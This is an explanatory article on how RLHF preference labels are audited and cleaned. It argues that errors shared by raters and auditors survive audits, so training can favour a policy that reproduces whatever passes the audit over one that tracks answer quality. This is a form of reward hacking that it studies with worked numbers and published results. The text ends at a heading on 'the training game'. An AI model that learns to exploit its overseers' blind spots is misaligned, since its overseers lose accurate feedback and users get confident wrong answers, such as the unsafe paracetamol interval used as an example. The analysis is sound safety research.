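# Auditor Blind Spots and the Regress of Cleaning Human Feedback Data

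## How human feedback is labelled, audited and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chat assistants, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good answer but can pay people to recognise one. The people who make these judgements are called raters, and each recorded choice is called a label. Raters make mistakes, so developers also run audits, in which a person or an automated system checks labels a second time. Developers can then correct or discard labels that look wrong.

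In a well-documented early example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a system that follows instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Training methods have since grown more elaborate, and models now supply many of the labels that people once gave. Leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

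### From one comparison to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks, "I took two paracetamol tablets an hour ago and still feel awful. Can I have a hot cold-and-flu drink as well?" and the system produces two answers. One explains that many of these drinks also contain paracetamol, and tells the user to check the packet and, if this one does, to leave at least four hours between doses. The other tells the user to go ahead, because the tablets treat the pain and the drink clears the nose, so the two do not overlap. The second answer is wrong and could lead to an overdose, but it is shorter and friendlier, and a rater who does not know what is in the drink may well choose it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of preference data that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

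The label records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. The preferred answer may still be wrong, since both answers in a comparison can be bad and the rater has to choose one. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by asking raters to rank four to nine answers. A ranking yields a comparison for every pair, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36.

Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

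$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_1) - r_\theta(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks $y_1$. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 0.73 and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores.

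Fitting means adjusting $\theta$ to make the recorded choices probable. For each label, the training procedure computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, and it lowers the average penalty step by step. The formula has no term for whether the rater was right. On the paracetamol label, the rater chose the wrong answer, so a reward model that scores the correct answer one point higher incurs a penalty of 1.31, while one that scores the wrong answer one point higher incurs 0.31.

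The scores then train the policy, which is the AI system itself, seen as a rule for producing answers. The policy produces answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A second term keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far can find answers that score highly for bad reasons. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves earlier training, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of

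$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back. No rater takes part in this step. The reward model applies whatever pattern it has picked up from the labels to answers that no person has judged.

### Random and systematic errors

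*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases among the reasons raters make mistakes. For training, whether errors follow a pattern matters more than what caused them.

A rater who means to click on the first answer but clicks on the second has made a random error. The next rater is no more likely to slip on that comparison than on any other. If each of three raters slips one time in ten, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and adding more raters pushes the figure towards zero. The reward model averages out some of these errors even when each comparison has only one rater, because slips on similar comparisons go in both directions and largely cancel.

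The paracetamol label, by contrast, is a systematic error, one that recurs predictably with some feature of the answer, here a confident tone on a subject the rater knows little about. If 70% of raters would choose the wrong answer, a single rater gives the wrong label 70% of the time, a majority of three gives it 78% of the time, and a majority of a hundred or so almost certainly gives it. Adding raters only gives a more precise measure of the majority's mistaken preference.

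*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a formula for how rating conditions shift preference labels. Let $p_0$ be the probability that raters prefer an answer under good conditions, $f$ the share of labels given under a distorting condition, and $\delta$ the change in that probability caused by the condition. The overall preference rate is then $p_0 + f\delta$. The shift, $f\delta$, does not depend on the number of labels, and it remains even if every rater judges independently. With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which a well-fitted reward model turns into a score advantage of about 0.12.

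Policy training can enlarge this seemingly harmless effect. At the mathematical optimum of the objective above, a score advantage of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by $e^{\Delta r / \beta}$. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set $\beta$ to 0.05 in its main runs, and at that value an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about eleven. Real training may not reach the optimum, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their inputs for illustration. They propose stress among raters as the distorting condition, but this is a hypothesis and they have not measured it.

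Raters tend to favour answers that agree with what the user already believes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which this bias gives agreement a higher score than correction, and under which training on the scores makes the policy agree with false beliefs more often. The RLHF textbook also lists length, formatting and the opening words of an answer as features that sway raters.

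It is hard to say how much of the error in real labels is random, because there are no known correct labels to check them against. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, taking the most common choice of three raters instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise that averaging could remove. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and the remaining disagreement must mix systematic error with honest differences of taste. The researchers still usually bought only one label per comparison, so that they could cover more comparisons.

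The RLHF textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from models have little noise but more bias. A comparison made by a person costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and one made by a model costs less than a cent.

### What an audit does

An auditor is a person, model or procedure that checks raters' labels. Checking every label by hand would roughly double the cost of labelling, so human audits usually cover a sample. The sample may be random, stratified (with a set share taken from each category so that rare kinds of item are not missed), or concentrated on items where raters disagreed.

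*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, uses the usual audit design, although its labels are categories rather than preferences. An expert relabelled 120 items, a stratified tenth of the test set, without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3%. A model from a family not used in the labelling audited the labels for *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a system that ranks products for online shoppers, and agreed with 43 of 45. With so few items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, and the developers call the audit a consistency check.

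A second panel of people can do the same job on a larger scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd raters with screened experts on a public dataset in which two crowd raters and two experts had judged every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where both pairs were unanimous, the experts' label differed from the crowd's 23.6% of the time, and the experts chose the opposite winner 9.2% of the time. This is a single-author preprint, but it suggests how much an expert audit could change. Expert labels can't simply be treated as the truth, though, because across the whole dataset the two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other half the time.

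Models can check far more labels than people can. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write criticisms of answers. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". It also flagged nonexistent faults more often than human reviewers did, so an auditor's flag is itself a judgement that can be wrong.

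Some audits only measure. Others lead to cleaning, in which the developer changes, drops or re-judges the labels that the auditor has flagged. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare 13 automated methods of cleaning preference data, most of which work in two steps: find the unreliable labels, then treat them. One of the finders is a committee of six reward models that vote on whether the rater chose the worse answer. As for the treatment, there are three rules for a disputed label:

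- **Replacement.** The auditor's label takes the place of the rater's. In a comparison of two answers this means flipping the label, so that the loser becomes the winner.
- **Dropping.** The developer removes the comparison from the data, and the reward model learns nothing from it. This has a cost, since even doubtful labels carry information: in the summarisation project, leaving out low-confidence labels or the less reliable raters generally made the reward model less accurate.
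- **Third-party decision.** Someone other than the rater and the auditor settles the matter. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes two versions for errors in medical answers, one in which a medical expert decides and one in which a fact-checker compares the text with authoritative published sources.

An auditor who knows that cold remedies often contain paracetamol would dispute the label in the example. Replacing the label would make the four-hour answer the winner, dropping it would delete the comparison, and a third party, perhaps a pharmacist, would probably side with the auditor. A label the auditor does not dispute stays unchanged under every rule, whether or not it is right. The amount of error left under each rule therefore depends on which labels the auditor leaves undisputed.

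### Three policies that training could produce

A third answer to the same prompt shows what an audit can miss. Like the correct answer, it warns that the drink may contain paracetamol, but it then briskly and confidently tells the user to leave two hours between doses, which is too short. Raters like it better than the cautious answer, though less than the cheerful "go ahead". The auditor looks for a warning about double dosing, finds one, and does not check the interval.

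| Answer to the prompt | Correct? | Raters | Auditor | Policy that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the packet; if it contains paracetamol, leave at least four hours | Yes | Like it least | Accepts it | Quality-tracking |
| Go ahead, the two do not overlap | No | Like it best | Overrules the raters | Rater-modelling |
| It may contain paracetamol, so leave two hours | No | Prefer it to the correct answer | Lets that preference stand | Pipeline-modelling |

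A quality-tracking policy gives the better answer, whether or not the labels agree. A rater-modelling policy gives the answers that raters would prefer, including when they are mistaken. A pipeline-modelling policy gives the answers that raters' labels would favour after auditors had corrected them. If the auditor's label replaces the rater's wherever they differ, the cleaned comparisons rank the two-hour answer first, the four-hour answer second and "go ahead" last. The pipeline-modelling policy reproduces that order, while the quality-tracking policy disagrees with one of the three cleaned labels, which counts as an error.

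These names describe only the answers each policy gives. The system itself may or may not have any notion of a rater or an audit. The three policies would give the same answer on most prompts, since raters are usually right when the question is easy, and would differ only where someone in the process errs. OpenAI's researchers recognised the underlying problem in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it perilous to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, because training gives the model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

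### The argument in brief

Raters make systematic errors, and an audit removes the ones auditors notice but leaves those that raters and auditors share. A policy that predicts what the whole process of rating and auditing will accept fits the cleaned labels better than one that tracks quality, so if more errors survive than training can tolerate, training will favour the first policy. Auditing the auditors removes more errors but leaves those that the new checkers also miss, so the same problem recurs. This regress would end only if some auditor's mistakes were unrelated to the raters', or rare enough for training to tolerate the errors that remain.

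## Which labelling errors survive an audit

The first premise of the argument is that the labels still wrong after an audit are exactly the ones that raters and auditors both get wrong. An auditor can't correct a mistake without seeing it, but the premise also depends on what the developer does when rater and auditor disagree. An ordinary audit leaves some errors behind for more mundane reasons too.

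### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, each with one answer that really is better. The raters chose the worse answer in 10,000 of them. An auditor then judges all 100,000 and chooses the worse answer in 5,000. The two error rates alone do not tell us how often both are wrong on the same comparison. For that we also need the correlation between their mistakes:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

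Here $p$ is the raters' error rate, $q$ is the auditor's, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is zero if the auditor errs equally often on the comparisons the raters got wrong and the ones they got right, and positive if the auditor errs more often on the ones they got wrong. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If each judgement is scored 1 when wrong and 0 when right, the covariance is $P(\text{both wrong}) - pq$ and the standard deviations are $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

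With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$, the first term is 0.005 and the square root is about 0.065. If the mistakes are independent, the rater and the auditor are both wrong on 500 comparisons. At a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on about 3,770. The auditor's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but the auditor misses 5% of the raters' errors in the first and 38% in the second. A correlation of 0.5 is high for these error rates, because the auditor is wrong on only 5,000 comparisons, which caps the correlation at about 0.69.

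| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85,500 | 88,770 |
| Only the raters wrong | 9,500 | 6,230 |
| Only the auditor wrong | 4,500 | 1,230 |
| Both wrong | 500 | 3,770 |

A comparison has only two possible labels, so when the rater and auditor are both wrong, they have chosen the same label and don't dispute it. The developer sees only the disputes, of which there are 14,000 if the mistakes are independent and 7,460 if they are correlated. The correlated audit looks better because auditor and raters agree on 92.5% of the labels instead of 86%, but it misses more than seven times as many errors.

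The audit also flags correct labels. If the auditor and the original labellers make mistakes independently, the auditor is right in 9,500 of the 14,000 disputes, so nearly a third of the flagged labels were correct.

### What the developer does with disputed labels

The three rules for disputed labels (replace the label, drop it, or let a third party decide) give very different results on these numbers. The table assumes that the third party always decides correctly.

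| Rule for disputed labels | Wrong labels left, independent mistakes | Wrong labels left, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's label replaces the rater's | 5,000 of 100,000 (5.0%) | 5,000 of 100,000 (5.0%) |
| The developer drops the comparison | 500 of 86,000 (0.6%) | 3,770 of 92,540 (4.1%) |
| A third party settles it correctly | 500 of 100,000 (0.5%) | 3,770 of 100,000 (3.8%) |

If the auditor's label always replaces the rater's, the cleaned data contain exactly the auditor's 5,000 mistakes, however strongly the two sets of mistakes are correlated. If the mistakes are independent, the audit introduced 4,500 of these errors by changing labels the rater had right. Only a tenth of the surviving errors are then shared, compared with three quarters at a correlation of 0.5. The premise is therefore false as stated under replacement. The weaker claim that every surviving error is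 one the auditor made holds under all three rules.

Dropping disputed labels makes the premise true, because a wrong label then stays only if the auditor also got it wrong. But the developer also loses the correct labels that the auditor wrongly disputed, 4,500 of them in the independent case. Dropping also changes the mix of labels that remain, as the paracetamol example shows. Its three answers make three comparisons. The auditor disputes the two correct labels, which favour "go ahead", so the developer drops them. The auditor does not dispute the wrong label, which favours the two-hour answer over the four-hour one, so it is the only one left.

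The same thing can happen to a whole category of questions. Suppose raters and auditors each choose the worse answer 60% of the time on questions about drug interactions, independently of each other within that category. They agree on the worse answer in 36% of comparisons and on the better one in 16%. Dropping the disputed comparisons leaves 69% of the category's labels wrong, up from 60%. Whenever the auditor is wrong more than half the time on some kind of question, dropping disputes raises the error rate for that kind of question, even while it lowers the rate for the whole dataset.

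Having a third party decide disputes also makes the premise true, but only if the third party never errs. One who got 5% of disputes wrong would add 700 errors in the independent case, for a total of 1,200, and about 370 in the correlated case, for a total of about 4,140. The rater and auditor would share none of the added errors, because they disagreed on all of those labels.

### Unchecked labels, slips and shared blind spots

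The auditor in the example so far checks every comparison, but human auditors usually check a sample. If this auditor checked a random tenth of the comparisons, about 9,000 wrong labels would survive because nobody looked at them. About 380 more would survive the check itself at a correlation of 0.5, or 50 if the mistakes were independent. Most errors that survive a typical human audit were therefore never checked, so they aren't evidence of what auditors can or can't see.

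Some errors in the labels an auditor checks survive by chance. All 500 joint errors in the independent case are of this kind. The auditor happened to make a mistake on a label the rater had also got wrong, without the two sharing a blind spot. A second auditor with the same error rate and equally unrelated mistakes would catch 475 of these errors.

A correlation of 0.5 needs some common cause. The simplest is a kind of comparison that raters and auditor always get wrong, with independent slips everywhere else. If $b$ is the number of comparisons in this blind spot, the joint errors are

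$$b + \frac{(10{,}000 - b)(5{,}000 - b)}{100{,}000 - b}$$

where the second term counts coincidences outside it. Setting the sum to 3,770 gives a blind spot of about 3,680 comparisons and about 90 coincidences. More auditing by similar people would remove the coincidences and leave the blind spot untouched. The next table follows the errors as the audit becomes more thorough, with a third party settling every dispute correctly.

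| Audit | Wrong labels left | In the shared blind spot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3,680 | 37% |
| One tenth checked | 9,380 | 3,680 | 39% |
| Half checked | 6,890 | 3,680 | 53% |
| All checked | 3,770 | 3,680 | 98% |
| All checked twice, by auditors with the same blind spot | 3,680 | 3,680 | Almost 100% |

The audits here remove almost two thirds of the wrong labels but none of the errors in the blind spot, so those make up a growing share of what is left. The premise therefore holds only after thorough auditing, and only if auditors share a blind spot. If their mistakes are independent, each further audit removes most of the remaining errors and no group of errors persists. Real blind spots are probably less absolute than this one. If auditors catch a given kind of error one time in ten, repeated checks will slowly reduce the number of such errors.

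Slips may also be less neutral than the example assumes, because letting a label stand is usually less work than changing it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting labels that a model had suggested, found a weak tendency to save effort by under-reporting errors. People with a less favourable attitude to AI left fewer errors uncorrected. An auditor who can see the existing label may therefore let more errors through than one who judges the comparison blind, and a second auditor with the same incentive may slip in the same direction.

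### Estimates of how many labels are wrong

To apply this arithmetic to a real dataset, a developer would need to know how many labels are wrong, and published estimates only count labels that some detector disagreed with. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an open-source error-finding tool called Cleanlab over five public preference datasets:

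| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Model | 6.09% |
| Anthropic-HH | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Cleanlab flags a label when a model confidently predicts a different one. That model has usually learned from other labels in the same dataset, so if raters consistently favour confident wrong answers, it learns to predict the same preference and the wrong labels look normal. A low rate of flagged labels can therefore mean that the labels are right or that they are wrong in a predictable way. A high rate can mean that raters erred, that they had different tastes, or that the model predicts poorly. If nearly half of the labels in SHP, which come from Reddit votes, really were wrong, the dataset would carry hardly more information than coin tosses. Pan and colleagues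 call their figures estimates and describe the flagged items as potentially noisy, and the method cannot support a stronger claim.

A different detector gives different figures for the same data. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight public reward models to score the answers in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For 7.11% of the labels, all eight models gave the rejected answer the higher score. For another 18.66%, only one to three models scored the rater's choice higher. All eight did so for just 37.07%. The "error rate" of Anthropic-HH could therefore be 7% (all eight models disagree with the rater), 26% (at least five disagree), 39% (Cleanlab's flags) or 63% (at least one disagrees). The Cleanlab figure isn't strictly comparable, because its method treats answers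 singly instead of in pairs, but that hardly explains a ninefold range.

Yeh and colleagues then had people look at the labels, which most cleaning studies don't do. They drew 40 comparisons from each of four levels of agreement among the reward models and gave each one to three new annotators, who could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Some of the labels that every reward model disagreed with are clearly mistakes. In one example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the chosen answer suggests asking the dog, while the rejected one suggests a bed and toys.

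The researchers looked for causes where the original label conflicted with both eight models and the majority of three new annotators. They attributed 64% of these cases to mislabelling. In another 18%, both answers were harmful, false or irrelevant, and the original rater had no way to say so. The remaining 18% came from subjective questions or different standards for a good answer. Even with this much disagreement, only about two-thirds of the labels were straightforward mistakes.

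If raters and reward models made the same error, the label would be among the 37% that all eight models agreed with. The researchers sampled that group too, and found that annotators chose the original label more often when more reward models agreed with it. But 40 comparisons are too few to measure an error rate of a few per cent, and the annotators may have overlooked the same things as the original raters.

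### How well cleaning works, and who judges

Cleaning methods that look for inconsistency are particularly weak against systematic errors. SelectiveRM, the method Pan and colleagues propose, adds how far apart two answers are in meaning to how badly the label on one fits the model's prediction for the other. It then discards labels that match poorly by this measure, in a proportion set by Cleanlab's estimate. This removes a stray label surrounded by similar answers with the opposite label. But suppose 100 similar answers were confident and wrong, and raters approved 90 of them. The ten correct labels would be the outliers, and the method would tend to discard them. The main tests do not cover this case, because the researchers created the noise by flipping labels at fixed rates of 5% to 20%.

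Two of the 13 methods that Yeh and Li compared have a similar problem. Both train eight reward models on the dataset that needs cleaning. One then drops the labels where the chosen answer has the smallest score advantage, and the other flips them. Yeh and colleagues had already warned that reward models trained this way can take on the errors of their data, so using them as auditors may leave the raters' errors undetected.

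The best results in that comparison came from outside reward models. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning then scored the trained models' answers. The table gives average scores for the two methods that flag a label when more than half of a six-model committee disagrees with it.

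| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged labels removed | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged comparisons beat leaving the data uncleaned every time, while flipping their labels made three of the four datasets worse. We would expect this from the worked example, since flipping flagged labels makes some correct ones wrong. To see why flipping failed, the researchers read 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2. Many had prompts that no answer could satisfy, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and some of the flagged labels were correct.

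Individual scores in these results should be read with some caution, because label quality alone can hardly explain a swing as large as the one on PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing only the labels that the whole committee opposed cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, whereas removing every label a majority opposed raised it to 8.48.

Yeh and colleagues flipped labels only where all eight reward models disagreed with the rater. They deleted low-agreement comparisons from the harmlessness part of the data, where both answers were often bad, and kept those that seemed to depend on taste. They trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original. On 100 test prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the cleaned-data model's answers at least as good as the other's 77% of the time.

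They also report that accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, with each model measured on its own test set. If the reward models also cleaned the second test set, part of that gain comes from easier test questions. Deleting hard cases and flipping labels towards a committee's view makes any dataset more predictable, whether or not the view is right.

The choice of judge matters because a judge that shares the raters' blind spot would not give a model a higher score for removing it. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o as a judge, on 200 prompts per comparison, even though GPT-4o was the cleaner in two of their 13 methods. Their two judges sometimes disagreed. When 10% to 40% of the UltraFeedback labels were removed by score advantage, GPT-4o rated the resulting model as good as or better than one trained on the uncleaned data 58% to 68% of the time, but the independent reward model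 gave it a lower average score at every threshold.

The reward-model committees may not be independent of GPT-4o. Yeh and colleagues say that such models are typically trained on datasets like UltraFeedback, whose scores came from GPT-4. A preference shared by GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore affect the cleaning and go unnoticed in the evaluation.

Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against people on 50 comparisons and found high agreement. That is good evidence that GPT-4o stands in well for human judges, but it can't show that both are right, because they also agree when they make the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that, without true labels to compare against, they can't say what proportion of the wrong labels a method finds or how many correct labels it flags. Without the first of those figures, one can't count the errors that survive an audit.

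### Cleaning with a small trusted set

Researchers can count exactly how many labelling errors survive an audit if they add the errors themselves. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three datasets whose labels mark single answers as good (1) or bad (0). They treated the existing labels as correct and set aside 5% of the training labels as a clean reference set. They then flipped some of the rest, with the chance of a flip varying from answer to answer.

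CleanRM neither flips nor drops suspect labels. It estimates two probabilities for each answer: $\mu$, the chance that a good answer received a 0, and $\nu$, the chance that a bad answer received a 1. The corrected label is

$$\hat{r}^* = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

where $r$ is the label in the data. With both chances at 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. A good answer gets a 1 four times in five, so its corrected label averages exactly 1, and that of a bad answer averages exactly 0. To find $\mu$ and $\nu$, the method adjusts them until the corrected labels, taken together with the content of the answers, resemble the reference set as closely as possible. The reward model then trains on a penalty corrected in the same way, so that on average it equals the penalty that true labels would have given.

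Results improved on all three datasets, as measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test labels that the reward model accounts for. A value of 1 means the model predicts the labels perfectly, and a negative value means it does worse than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
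| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

The gains carried over to training. A policy built on the open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 for safety with correction and 0.665 without it on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

So a small amount of trusted data can undo a good deal of the damage from labelling errors, even when the errors depend on the answer. But this experiment treats the reference set as correct by definition. Its labels come from the same original data as the test set's, so any errors in that data are treated as correct in both sets. UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, so a perfect score there would mean reproducing GPT-4's opinions.

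Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could get clean labels through expert auditing or repeated annotation. If the experts shared a blind spot with the raters, their reference labels would repeat the raters' errors there. The estimated chance of error in those cases would be close to zero, and the correction would leave the wrong labels unchanged, even if the same experts labelled a larger reference set.

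### Assertive wording as a shared blind spot

Seeing a shared blind spot directly requires raters, checkers and a third judgement more careful than either. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) come close to this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked several language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, using hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction called for a cautious and uncertain tone, another for an authoritative and persuasive one, and two more varied the complexity of the language. A baseline had no style instruction.

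One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 outputs, much as raters do. A separate group, closer to auditors, marked specific errors and was instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully annotated a subset of 300 outputs to estimate the true error rates. The next table gives the percentage of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding those where the model refused to answer.

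| Style of output | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only 57% as many as the researchers did in cautious outputs, 21% in baseline outputs and 9% in assertive ones.

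The researchers' figures are less reliable than the crowdworkers'. The researchers annotated 300 outputs across five styles, or about 60 per style, so part of the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. Cautious outputs were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they say their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The decline in the crowdworkers' figures is based on more outputs, and it appeared again when the researchers sorted outputs by how assertive a third group of crowdworkers found them, regardless of the instruction that had produced them.

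Assertiveness, which hid errors from the checkers, also went with higher overall quality scores from the raters, with a correlation of 0.68. The study doesn't show how much of this is causal, since good answers may also sound more assured. But if raters prefer a wrong answer partly because it sounds confident, and checkers miss the error for the same reason, nobody disputes the label and it survives under every rule.

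Two further results suggest how this happens. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though their factual correctness doesn't depend on the prompt. An overall impression seems to have influenced what should have been a separate check. In an earlier round of the study, crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but people who are misled by the same thing can agree and still be wrong.

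Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, but later work has found similar problems. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on confident wording in more than one language. Both suggest that the problem will persist as models write better.

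*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme result. When a model gave neither sources nor an explanation, participants agreed with its wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with its right answers only 67.2% of the time. They were also more confident and spent less time when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this reversal to having deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, and they do not claim that it holds in general. But an audit selects errors in a similar way, because the ones that pass it are those people find convincing. A further check by similar people may therefore do worse on these errors than its overall accuracy would suggest.

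Hosking and colleagues propose using a pool of trained, incentivised annotators, or carefully aggregating several people's judgements. Training may well help, because looking things up properly takes skill as well as time. The evidence on incentives is less encouraging. *Bias in the Loop* found that bonus payments for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well people corrected labels, though the task was different.

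Model auditors may escape some of these mistakes. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and language models judge arguments that contain logical fallacies, and found that cues about an argument's source biased people more than models. But the models rated appeals to nature and to tradition as relatively sound, and were more confident about the fallacies they rated highly. People tended to accept hasty generalisations, but with relatively low confidence. A developer could use that low confidence to choose which human labels to recheck, but the same method would miss errors that a model makes confidently.

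## Why cleaned labels can favour a policy that predicts the audit

In the worked example, the audit with correlated mistakes left 3,770 of 100,000 labels wrong, even though a third party settled every dispute correctly. The next step of the argument concerns what a model learns from those labels. It runs as follows:

1. Training favours the policy that best fits the labels.
2. Each surviving error counts against a quality-tracking policy, because that policy disagrees with the label.
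3. Surviving errors do not count against a pipeline-modelling policy, because that policy agrees with them.
4. Training therefore favours the pipeline-modelling policy over the quality-tracking one.

How well each policy fits is a matter of arithmetic. Most of the dispute is over whether fit decides the outcome.

### How well each policy fits the labels

| Policy | Agreement with the raw labels | Agreement with the cleaned labels |
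|---|---|---|
| Rater-modelling | 100% | 93.77% |
| Pipeline-modelling | 93.77% | 100% |
| Quality-tracking | 90% | 96.23% |

The audit corrected 6,230 labels. The rater-modelling policy reproduces those labels as they were before the audit, and the pipeline-modelling policy reproduces the corrected versions. There were 10,000 wrong labels before the audit and 3,770 after it, and the quality-tracking policy disagrees with every wrong label in each case.

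Cleaning lifts the quality-tracking policy from last place to second, well above the rater-modelling policy but still 3.77 points behind the policy that predicts what passes the audit. A developer who compared only the quality-tracking and rater-modelling policies would conclude that the audit had worked.

The quality-tracking policy doesn't have the highest agreement under the other rules for disputed labels either. If the auditor's label always replaces the rater's, the quality-tracking policy agrees with 95% of the cleaned labels and the rater-modelling policy with 92.54%. Dropping disputed comparisons leaves only the labels on which rater and auditor agreed, so the rater-modelling and pipeline-modelling policies both agree with all of them, while the quality-tracking policy agrees with 95.9%. Dropping these comparisons removes many of the raters' mistakes from the data, but no remaining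 label contradicts a policy that would repeat them.

The pipeline-modelling policy scores 100% by definition, and a real model could approach that score only by learning to predict which errors survive. A model that learned the pattern of the shared blind spot but could not predict the roughly 90 coincidences outside it would agree with 99.91% of the cleaned labels.

In RLHF, the labels affect the policy through the reward model, so the difference in fit first appears in the reward model. Suppose a reward model always scores the truly better answer 3.24 points higher, the lead that minimises its average penalty when 3.77% of labels are wrong. Its penalty is 0.04 on each correct label and 3.28 on each wrong one, so the wrong labels account for 77% of the total penalty despite making up less than 4% of the data. A reward model that ranked answers as the cleaned labels do, with the same lead,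 would reduce the average penalty from 0.16 to 0.04. On the paracetamol prompt, it would score the two-hour answer above the four-hour one, and policy training would then push the system towards the two-hour answer.

### Human simulators, regular errors and the training game

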